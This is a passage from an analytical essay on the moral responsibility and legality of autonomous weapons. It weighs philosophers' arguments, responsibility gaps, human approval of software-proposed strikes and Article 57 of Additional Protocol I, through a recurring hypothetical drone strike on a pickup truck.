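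For the fifth, they compare the commander to an accountant, whose permission to see a client's confidential papers doesn't allow him to send them to another firm. They also say that the enemy would wrong soldiers by sending trained dogs or children to kill them, however accurate the attacks.

This argument distinguishes a long-range gun from an autonomous weapon more clearly than the others do. When a soldier fires a gun, the soldier does the targeting. The same is true of a submarine officer who launches a missile at people he will never see. He can still understand the seriousness of what he is doing, in part because he knows that he and his fellow citizens are vulnerable too. A remote crew is in the officer's position. An autonomous weapon does its own targeting, so by this argument the killing is no longer permissible, even if the distance is the same.

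The argument also avoids the problem of bad motives. It requires the killer to be capable of acting for moral reasons, whether or not he does, and a bored or hateful pilot still has that capacity.

An anonymous referee for the paper posed a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is a mere tool, and the person who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it. The paper rejects the second half, arguing that a machine could follow the rules as well as people do by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without understanding why the rules matter.

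They grant the first half, however, and this weakens their position more than they seem to notice. A weapon that attacks any fast pickup with three people in it might count as a tool, and then the argument gives no reason to object to it. A much more careful classifier would count as doing its own targeting, and the argument would condemn its use. There are other good objections to the crude weapon, but it seems odd that the victims' complaint about permission would apply only to the more careful one.

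The argument's reliance on moral equality is a larger problem. Critics of that doctrine, like Strawser, tie the permission to kill to the justice of the cause. On their view, the four attackers lose their right not to be killed because they unjustly threaten others. They haven't ceded that right to anyone in particular, so it is less clear why only a person may kill them.

Skerker and colleagues want to explain an aversion to autonomous weapons that they think comes from how soldiers understand their profession. They don't try to convince these critics, and they take no position on whether the aversion outweighs the weapons' benefits. One of them doesn't share the feeling that being killed by a robot would be worse than being killed by a terrorist.

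Their account also fits wars between regular armies better than it fits most drone campaigns. It covers insurgents who wear uniforms, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. Four attackers with rifles hidden in a pickup probably don't qualify, so it's unclear on this account whether the software wrongs them. Civilians such as the farm workers accept some risk of unintended death in proportionate attacks, on this account, but they keep the right not to be attacked directly, so neither the software nor the crew had permission to target them.

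Someone who approves the software's proposals can meet this argument's requirement more easily than those of the other three. She has the capacity to appreciate the value of life, even if she approves the strike after two seconds without using it. One could object that in two seconds she isn't really the one who targets the truck, but then we need to know how much deciding counts as targeting, and we can't learn that from a test based on capacity.

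### The freedom not to fire

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but rarely obliges a particular soldier to kill a particular one. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks this freedom matters. His argument, roughly, is:

1. A person who may lawfully kill someone can still decide not to.
2. It is valuable for that possibility to remain open until the moment of killing, because it leaves room for mercy, pity or second thoughts.
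3. Once people have activated an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever matches its target profile and can't decide otherwise.
4. So replacing the person with the weapon removes something valuable, even if both would have killed the same people.

In the matched strikes the crew does fire, but until then the people in the truck have some chance that it won't. With the software, their only chance of being spared is whatever its designers provided for.

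The designers could program many kinds of restraint into the weapon, such as never attacking soldiers who are bathing, or holding fire at random one time in ten. Holding fire at random would give the people in the truck a better chance of being spared than most crews would, but nobody would call it mercy. So Leveringhaus has to value the reason for holding back as well as the chance that it happens, which brings his argument close to the one about acting for the right reasons.

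Mercy may also harm others. Heller replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that refusing to kill when killing is lawful is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it, because of the unintended consequences. If the crew spares the four attackers, the soldiers at the checkpoint may die. Heller adds that biases and negative emotions inevitably accompany compassion. A crew might, for instance, find it easier to pity people who look like them.

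If the truck contains the farm workers, they are usually saved by doubt rather than mercy, as when someone looks again at the supposed rifles and isn't sure. The freedom not to fire seems most valuable in this case, but such doubt reduces errors, and the matched comparison already makes the chance of error equal. Leveringhaus's argument is therefore left with only mercy towards people whom the crew rightly believes it may kill. That mercy may be worth something, but it is much less than the discretion people usually have in mind when they ask for human control.

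An approver has this freedom only if she has time for second thoughts and her orders don't require her to approve every match.

### The human in the comparison

In these arguments, the alternative to software is a person who can weigh a case, respect an enemy and hold fire. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, denies that this person exists. He accuses critics of imagining a fighter who perceives the world accurately, understands it rationally, isn't swayed by negative emotions and reliably turns thought into action. He argues that decades of psychological research show how badly bias, emotion and physical limits distort decisions, especially in combat, and predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers "ever have or ever will".

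His criticism is a serious problem for those of the four arguments that depend on what soldiers actually do with their moral reasons or their discretion. It hardly affects the argument from Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, because a frightened and biased soldier still has the capacity they care about.

The comparison also changes when the human is a remote operator. Heller lists noise, heat, fatigue, anger and above all fear as the main causes of bad decisions in combat. A crew on another continent may be tired, angry and biased, but it isn't afraid of dying. So the operator in the first pickup strike is probably closer to the idealised human than an infantryman under fire would be.

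In 2025 the journal that had published Heller's article published replies to it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, objected that he treats human soldiers as irredeemably flawed and compares them with machines that are partly imaginary. Developers often build and test such systems on small, synthetic or unsuitable datasets. The legal scholar Marta Bo added that we lack clear benchmarks for human decisions, and that a system's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a battlefield.

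Heller answered that the same is true of people, since no army can train its soldiers for every situation. Software can be trained on many more situations than a soldier can. Armies also can't expose trainees to a realistic fear of death, so training reveals little about how they will behave when they fear for their lives. He is right that critics need to compare the faults of software with those of soldiers. But this doesn't show that the software's faults are smaller, and he no longer claims to know that they will be. In 2025 he held that autonomous weapons may do better than soldiers in many situations. He expects this fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. The burden of proof falls on the state that wants to use the weapon.

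Bo also argued that telling civilians from combatants takes more than recognising objects. Heller replied that the law of war mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, because soldiers are bad at reading other people's minds. He mocked her example of mistaking a pickup for a tank, since people and machines both tell the two apart by appearance.

That seems right about tanks. But Heller concedes that human judgement is sometimes necessary to decide whether civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. The truck approaching the checkpoint is a similar case, because anyone can see that it is a pickup but it is hard to work out what the people in it intend to do.

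The deepest disagreement is about what counts as an objection. Schwarz and Renic think it matters that machines have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Heller finds no reason why this would make war more violent. He considers it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians and cause soldiers less unnecessary suffering.

But someone can think the victims are owed a human decision without claiming that it would save lives. Heller's test is whether the weapon complies with the law at least as well as people do, and the software passes it in the matched pickup strikes. His critics can still say that the software's strike wronged the people in the truck. Heller's challenge has more force against anyone who would accept extra civilian deaths to keep a human in charge. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't insist on that, and neither do Skerker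 and his co-authors.

The two sides would also differ in how they judge a person who approves strikes. On Heller's reasoning, whether she should stay depends on whether she prevents more unlawful deaths than she causes. Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a weapon in advance involves as much human agency and judgement as deciding to kill in the moment. The same question applies to someone who works through a list of targets that software has already chosen, because being present at the moment of killing doesn't by itself show how much agency or judgement she exercises.

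## Who is morally responsible when the wrong person is killed

How much a person really decided matters most after a mistake. Suppose the pickup was carrying the four farm workers and the missile killed them all. Their families will want to know who is to blame. If a crew fired, we can at least list the people involved, but if software selected the truck, some philosophers doubt that anyone on the list would deserve the blame. They call this a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

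### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), using mostly peaceful examples such as elevators and space vehicles. On his account, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have real alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual helps the operator meet these conditions by describing what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

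Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were hard to cross and steers accordingly. If it drives into a hole, the operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the rover was acting on experience it gained after landing. A machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors, and Matthias denied that its error rate could settle who is responsible for them. He thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

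Matthias also described a simpler rover, which a technician on Earth steers by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the rover falls into a hole. He says nobody is responsible in this case either. A drone crew has a much shorter delay, but it also acts on a limited picture of a distant place. Having a person at the controls therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will be to blame.

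The argument about learning applies best to a weapon that keeps learning after delivery. If developers stopped training the pickup software before delivery, testers can measure how often it confuses pipes with rifles, even if they can't explain why.

### Sparrow's argument against using the weapon

Sparrow made the gap into a case against autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

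1. A way of fighting is permissible only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can't fairly hold the programmers responsible, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon may make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We can't fairly hold the commander responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choice of target but don't determine it.
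4. We can't hold the machine responsible, because we can't punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow allows for accidents in the first step by saying that a weapon fails the test if its nature typically leaves nobody responsible. He thinks we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. He adds the practical argument that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them.

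The fourth step matters least in the case of the pickup. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step, but switching off the software that chose the truck would hardly count as punishment. Sparrow grants that a future machine might suffer in a way that moved us to pity. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers with machines.

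Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a killing might be neither the commander's responsibility nor the weapon's. Children act too independently for their commanders to control them fully, but they don't understand enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons.

However, Sparrow didn't think the weapons of 2007 had reached it. He compared them to artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The pickup software has no aims of its own. It matches a truck to a profile that other people chose or trained, so by his standard it is probably closer to the artillery shell than to the child. His argument would better fit a weapon that planned its own missions and revised its own priorities.

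### Whether the commander can escape responsibility

Most of the replies attack the third step. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) address the comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller say the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is similarly responsible if the learner crashes.

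They accept that responsibility gaps like the one Sparrow describes exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger, and if their parents couldn't have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But no adult had armed those boys and sent them out to kill. A commander who sends out a weapon has done something comparable to what Kony's lieutenants did, at least if she knows the weapon can't reliably tell farm workers from attackers.

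In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that Sparrow's conclusion depends on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm. A commander has that control if she can choose between using the weapon and leaving it in its hangar. Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside what she would also have to know to be responsible. This omission matters a great deal in the pickup case, because the commander may have had every reason to believe that the software could recognise irrigation pipe.

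Wood (2024) makes the broadest claim, that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. It seems right that they are responsible for the decision, but "everything" goes too far if, say, the manufacturer hid a fault that no commander could have found. The commander would be responsible for sending the weapon, but most of us wouldn't blame her for the deaths.

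Armies hold commanders to a strict standard. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, points out that a company commander keeps command responsibility for what her Marines do in a firefight, even though she can't control each of them. The analogy to weapons is imperfect, because a Marine who murders a prisoner is also responsible, whatever his commander's share. If a weapon does the killing, the commander has to bear all the responsibility because the weapon can't bear any.

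Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, goes further than the others and calls Sparrow's picture incoherent, because in it the weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers seem to be a counterexample to this argument. But Robillard's positive view, that there are "no killer robots, just us", is more persuasive. On this view, which he summarises in the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), the people who built, trained, approved and launched the weapon jointly selected the pickup. Dividing the responsibility among them may be hard, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible.

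Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. A defence minister who had signed one might be more careful about which weapons she bought. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone at fault, just as paying for a stranger's broken window doesn't mean you broke it. The families would learn who had agreed to answer for the deaths, which is only part of what Sparrow thinks we owe them.

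### Risks that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller also reject the first step. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building every bridge to survive such a flood would have been a waste. They call the reliability a system must have its "tolerance level", which they think depends on how bad failures would be, who would suffer them and what it would take to prevent them.

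A weapon would have a tolerance level too. Governments would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only under the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some civilians might still die even if everybody did their job. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. In such cases, they distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells a valuable drug with a known, rare side effect does nothing blameworthy, but it may owe compensation to the people it harms.

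Simpson and Müller's argument for why civilians should accept this doesn't rely on the total number of lives saved, since that could justify sacrificing a few people for the rest. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. The last policy below is their own addition.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
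|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more people than the second, but a million people could object that it makes them five times less safe than doing nothing would. Nobody could make that objection to the last policy. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the last policy, because they could remove all risk to one side's soldiers while making the other side's civilians somewhat safer.

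Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. Civilians' risk of unjust death from a force that includes autonomous weapons must be lower than their risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. They conclude that states should regulate the weapons rather than ban them.

The matched pickup strikes don't meet the first condition because they carry equal chances of misidentification, so the farm workers gain nothing from the software. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because *r*₂ depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. If the software is half as likely to make a mistake but attacks three times as many trucks, the road becomes more dangerous. Simpson and Müller mention the temptation to fight more often as a separate objection, but it seems to belong in this calculation.

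They suggest that a weapon could safely hunt the pickups with mounted heavy machine guns that Islamic State used in Syria. Recognizing these is easier than identifying long objects in the back of a truck. Someone also has to check that the weapon stays within its tolerance level by counting wrongful deaths over many strikes, because a single strike, such as one on four farm workers, can't show whether it did.

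Purves and Jenkins have a simpler reply, which Skerker and colleagues repeat. If an autonomous weapon never made a mistake, it would be odd to object that nobody would be accountable if it did. This is a good answer to worries about war crimes, but a weaker one to Sparrow's first step, which also covers the deaths of legitimate targets. It also does little to address weapons that do make mistakes. Even if a weapon made half as many errors, the family of each person killed by mistake would have as strong a complaint as before.

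### Whether a crew does better

A remotely piloted strike involves many people, and each of them can have a reasonable excuse when the wrong person is killed. Suppose an analyst reports "possible rifles" in a pickup, and the person who relays the message leaves out "possible", which is the only clear mistake anyone makes. The legal adviser says a strike on armed attackers would be lawful. The commander relies on the analyst and the adviser, and the pilot relies on the commander.

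The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails. The same is true of chains of people. The wrong person can be killed because several people were each a little careless, or even though nobody was, for example when pipes looked like rifles and a truck was seconds from a checkpoint.

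In that last case, the crew leaves the same responsibility gap as the software. Sparrow could answer that he allows for such accidents, whereas an autonomous weapon has the gap built in. But a military can also build the gap into its human procedures, by splitting the work so finely that nobody ever sees enough to be at fault. Its remotely piloted strikes would then also be wrong by the first step of his argument.

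The members of a human crew can explain their decisions. An investigator can ask the analyst why she thought the objects might be rifles, and ask the commander why he didn't wait another minute. Their answers may be self-serving, and armed forces may not actually ask. When software selects the target, an investigator can question the people who chose, tested and deployed it, but perhaps none of them ever had a reason for attacking this particular truck.

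### When approval carries responsibility

If software proposes the pickup and a person approves it, hers is the obvious name to give the families. Whether she deserves it depends on four things, which build on Matthias's conditions:

- She needs knowledge. She must see more than the software's verdict, and know how often such verdicts are wrong.
- She needs enough time to look at the evidence and form her own view.
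- She needs the authority to refuse, without a quota or a superior who treats every refusal as a failure.
- She must be able to foresee the result, including which truck the missile will hit and who else is nearby.

All of these come in degrees, so her responsibility does too.

The first is easy to get wrong. An approver who hears that the software catches 90% of attackers may think a flagged truck is almost certainly hostile, although about five in six flagged trucks were harmless in the invented example above. If nobody told her this, the people who trained her bear much of the responsibility for her mistake. If she knew and still approved the strike only because the truck was flagged, she was reckless.

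Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, report concerns that decision-support systems worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. An operator who had ten minutes and a clear video but didn't look has little excuse, even if she was biased. She has a better excuse if her superiors knew about these biases and still gave her 200 trucks to review in an hour. Her superiors are then responsible for creating the conditions in which she was likely to fail, much as a driver who gets drunk is responsible for being unable to brake later.

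When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The approver with 18 seconds per truck is an example. She formally made the decision, so an inquiry can discipline her and take no action over the software, the workload or the people who chose them.

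In 2007, Sparrow described research on displays that would show fighter pilots moving icons that software had already marked as friend or foe. He asked whether we could still hold a pilot responsible for acting on a wrong icon. He also warned that blaming the officer who orders an autonomous weapon into battle may be unfair. A rule that a human must approve every strike can therefore assign formal responsibility to someone it is unjust to blame.

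She may also blame herself. Alexander argues that people who work closely with autonomous weapons may come to feel responsible for what the weapons do and suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Such guilt is understandable, but it isn't evidence that she was at fault.

### The farm workers' deaths under each arrangement

If a crew selected the pickup and fired, responsibility falls mainly on whoever was careless, perhaps the person who left out the word "possible" or the commander who could safely have waited for a better view. The commander must answer for the decision even if she isn't to blame for it. If everyone took reasonable care, the deaths were a blameless mistake, but the state still owes the families an explanation and compensation.

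If the software proposed the truck as a target, the approver's responsibility depends on the conditions she worked under. If she had the original video, several minutes and a real power to refuse, she is in much the same position as the commander of a crew, and shares responsibility with those who supplied the software. If she had 18 seconds and a ranked list, most of the responsibility falls on the officers who organised the work that way, though she keeps a share if she noticed something odd about the rifles and approved the strike anyway.

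A supervisor who can only override the weapon is responsible for failing to stop it if she could have. If she watches the farm workers unload pipe for three minutes and does nothing, she has let them die. She is hardly more responsible than a bystander if she has only two seconds and a flashing icon to go on. The commander who activated the weapon has to answer for using it, and a commander who knew the override was useless can't cite it as a safeguard.

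When no one supervises the weapon, the commander who chose its target profile, area and hours may be responsible. If she set it to attack fast pickups with several occupants on a road that farm workers use every morning, the deaths were predictable and she is to blame, even though she never saw the truck. If she kept to the approved conditions and the weapon failed because it was poorly tested, the engineers and the officials who approved it are to blame.

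The case is hardest when the weapon performed exactly as its tests predicted, and killing the farm workers was one of the errors everyone expected. Matthias would say that an error rate doesn't make anybody responsible for these four deaths. But the officials who accepted the rate knew that the weapon would kill some people like them, and we can ask those officials why they thought that was acceptable. If the rate was as low as they could make it and lower than a crew's, they may have a good answer. If nobody measured the rate on roads like this one, they are to blame for risking other people's lives without knowing how large the risk was.

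## Whether the law of war requires human judgement in each attack

The officials who accepted the software's error rate may be to blame for the farm workers' deaths without having broken any law. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so lawyers have to apply rules that diplomats wrote with human soldiers in mind. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

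The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined the Protocol. It also mainly covers wars between states, whereas many drone campaigns target armed groups. But most governments accept its core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed and also covers civil wars.

### Who has to verify the target

Article 48 contains the basic duty of distinction. Article 51 adds the proportionality rule and forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon whose effects the user can't limit as the Protocol requires. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

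One could apply these articles to a strike without asking who or what chose the target. Article 57, on precautions, is harder to apply that way because it gives duties to particular people. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. They must also choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. When a crew strikes the pickup, these people are the commander and the staff who prepared the decision. Software can't hold a legal duty, so people must still hold these duties in an algorithmic strike. The dispute is about when they must verify the targets.

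Article 57 also requires an attack to be stopped if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify who must stop it. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that this duty falls only on those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel the attack. A Reaper crew that sees a child climb down from the targeted pickup can call off the strike, but a commander whose weapon is out of radio contact can't. It's unclear whether the law excuses her or faults her for choosing a weapon she couldn't call back.

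### One missile or a day's patrol

All these duties apply to "an attack", which Article 49 defines only as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. A missile fired at a pickup is clearly an attack. But suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol the road for eight hours and it destroys ten trucks. If the whole patrol is one attack, a single human decision in the morning may cover it, but if each strike is a separate attack, somebody must have planned or decided on each one.

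Whether strikes on ten trucks count as one attack or ten also affects proportionality. Suppose nine of the trucks carry only attackers, and the tenth carries one low-level fighter and three children. The children's deaths might be judged proportionate to destroying all ten trucks, but hardly to killing that one fighter.

Counting each truck separately solves the problem only if someone or something checks who is in each truck when it arrives. If the commander knows before launch only that one truck in ten carries three children, the expected toll is 0.3 children per truck, and every truck looks as acceptable as the patrol as a whole.

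The Protocol offers some support for both ways of counting. Several NATO members have declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it, which suggests that an attack can have many parts. But Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. The drafters were thinking of carpet bombing, which differs from hitting trucks one by one, but the same reasoning seems to count against treating strikes on trucks hours and kilometres apart as a single attack.

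Treating the whole patrol as one attack and then leaving the weapon unsupervised raises another problem. If the attack lasts eight hours, the duty to cancel it presumably does too, and it is hard to see how anything can "become apparent" to the people responsible if none of them is watching.

Governments have been discussing these weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. These limits address the size of an attack indirectly. If a patrol may last only ten minutes and cover one stretch of road, it matters much less whether the patrol counts as one attack or several.

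### Judgement at the time or judgement in advance

On a case-by-case reading of Article 57, a person must assess each target at the time of the attack. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the objectives.
2. They can't verify an objective without knowing which one it is.
3. Whether something is a lawful target can change within minutes, because fighters surrender and trucks change hands.
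4. So a person must verify each target shortly before the weapon strikes it.

On an advance-judgement reading, a commander decides on the attack when she launches the weapon:

1. The duties fall on people, and Article 57 doesn't fix how long before impact they must carry them out.
2. Soldiers may lawfully use weapons that they can't steer or watch after firing, such as artillery or radar-seeking missiles.
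3. What the law requires with such weapons is that the user can foresee their effects and limit them.
4. So a commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long can exercise the necessary judgement beforehand.

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments about this disagreement. His question, reprinted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was whether compliance with the law always needed human judgement during selection and engagement, or whether people could sometimes exercise that judgement more indirectly, for instance before the system selected a target.

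The case-by-case reading seems too strong as an account of existing law. It would outlaw using the radar-hunting Harpy as designed, and governments haven't generally treated such weapons as illegal. The reading is much more plausible for targets like the pickup, because whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is in it and what they are doing.

In the matched strikes, the crew's strike meets both readings if they checked the truck properly. The software's strike fails the case-by-case reading whoever was in the truck, even though its chance of error was the same. Whether it meets the advance-judgement reading depends on what the commander knew before launch. She has a good case that it does if she tested the weapon on this road and activated it for ten minutes after soldiers had closed the road to civilians. She can't claim to have limited the weapon's effects if she left it active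 for a day among farm traffic, where most of the trucks it flagged would be harmless.

The advance-judgement reading is also more demanding than it first appears, because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything "feasible". In the matched comparison the aircraft is already sending video, so it would presumably be feasible for a person to look at it. This second check could help even if the person is no more accurate than the software. Suppose each wrongly judges 5% of harmless trucks to be attackers. If their errors were independent, only one harmless truck in 400 would fail both checks, though more attackers would get through as well. In practice the same pipes would probably fool both, so the gain would be smaller. But if there is a gain, a commander who leaves the person out has to give a reason, such as that the enemy is jamming the link or the truck is two seconds from the checkpoint.

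Both readings assume that the person judging is looking at evidence, and some new software makes that less certain. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models, which can plan and carry out a task in several steps. A commander might ask such an agent to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would then choose what data to collect, reconcile conflicting reports and decide when it had enough evidence. Davidovic argues that this hands initiative and interpretation to the software, so the human judgement that the expert group calls for has little effect. Davidovic therefore argues that armed forces shouldn't use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles in lethal operations.

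An analyst who helps plan the strike on the pickup also interprets evidence for the commander, but unlike an agent doing the same work, she has her own duties under Article 57. If an agent does the work, the commander may not know which reports it discarded.

### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this article, but its own directive on autonomous weapons also requires legal reviews.

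Reviewers can establish that the targeting software is accurate enough to use against tanks in open desert but unfit for a road that farmers use. But they can't determine in advance whether a particular truck is carrying pipes rather than weapons. If the software keeps learning after delivery, it may also no longer behave as it did when they approved it.

If the law allows human judgement to be made in advance, much of the protection for civilians has to come from testing, because nobody will check the individual truck. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore urged governments to keep draft requirements that systems be tested in realistic and variable conditions and be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The expert group removed all references to those four qualities from its final report, according to Human Rights Watch's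 *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Humanity, public conscience and a human hearing

Lawyers who find no clear rule in Article 57 sometimes turn to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. The Protocol's version protects people in cases no treaty covers, under principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine select people to kill violates these principles even if it makes no mistakes. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that delegates at the General Assembly heard a similar argument in 2023, that an algorithm might determine what is legal but never what is ethical.

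The Martens Clause is probably too vague to justify a ban on its own. Many lawyers regard it as a reminder that customary law still applies, or as a guide to interpreting unclear rules, and governments disagree about what humanity requires here. Opinion polls may be some evidence of public conscience, but no court has treated a poll as enough to outlaw a weapon.

The philosopher Peter Asaro made a more specific argument in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012). He thinks the requirement for human judgement is already implicit in the law:

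1. Killing someone is lawful only if it isn't arbitrary.
2. To avoid arbitrariness, someone must consider the particular case, which includes interpreting the rules and weighing reasons not to kill.
3. Only a person can do this, for much the same reason that we wouldn't accept an automated court, however accurate its verdicts.
4. So people may not delegate the decision to kill to an automated process.

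Asaro thinks human approval is enough only if the approver has time to deliberate, has adequate information and training, and is accountable for the decision. An approver with 18 seconds per truck would therefore not give the passengers the hearing Asaro has in mind.

But the crew doesn't give the people in the pickup a hearing either, if that means a chance to answer the accusation. A human being only considers the evidence against them. The law also lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers because of their status, without inquiring into what each has done.

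Asaro's analogy works better where someone's conduct decides whether others may kill him. This applies to civilians who may be taking part in the fighting and to police work, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread to policing, where their use would probably be incompatible with that rule. If the four men in the pickup are soldiers in uniform, Asaro is asking for more than the law of war has usually given them. If they may be farm workers, their case does have to be considered, but Asaro still needs a separate reason why a person must do it.

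### When a mistaken killing is a crime

A state can break the law of war without any individual committing a crime. Under the Rome Statute (1998), the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

To prove a war crime, prosecutors must show what was in the accused's mind. The Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who honestly believed that the software would hit only attackers meets neither condition. Other courts have sometimes accepted less. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, though not negligence, could be enough for the crime of attacking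 civilians.

Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If the software mistakes irrigation pipe for rifles, no subordinate has attacked civilians on purpose and the software has no intent, so there is no crime for the commander to have prevented.

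The case is different if the commander expected the error, which depends partly on the size of the attack. If the software has a 5% error rate and she releases the weapon against one pickup, she knows only that there is a risk. But if 990 harmless trucks pass over a day, the software is effectively certain to flag at least one, so she knows that civilians will die, though not which ones. She could still say that she was directing the strikes at the attackers, so a prosecutor might have a better chance with the charge of knowingly causing clearly excessive harm.

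A crew that honestly mistook the pipes for rifles wouldn't be guilty of a war crime either. In both cases the state may owe compensation if the strike was unlawful, because a state's responsibility doesn't generally depend on anyone's criminal intent.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In *Box V* (2026), the coalition also welcomed a draft paragraph under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Such a rule would keep a commander from blaming the software, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent or knowledge.

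### What the Red Cross, the United States and the campaigners want

According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the Red Cross told the expert group in March 2026 that a new text should clarify how existing law applies and add specific measures, rather than just restate the law. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and to ban target profiles that represent people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

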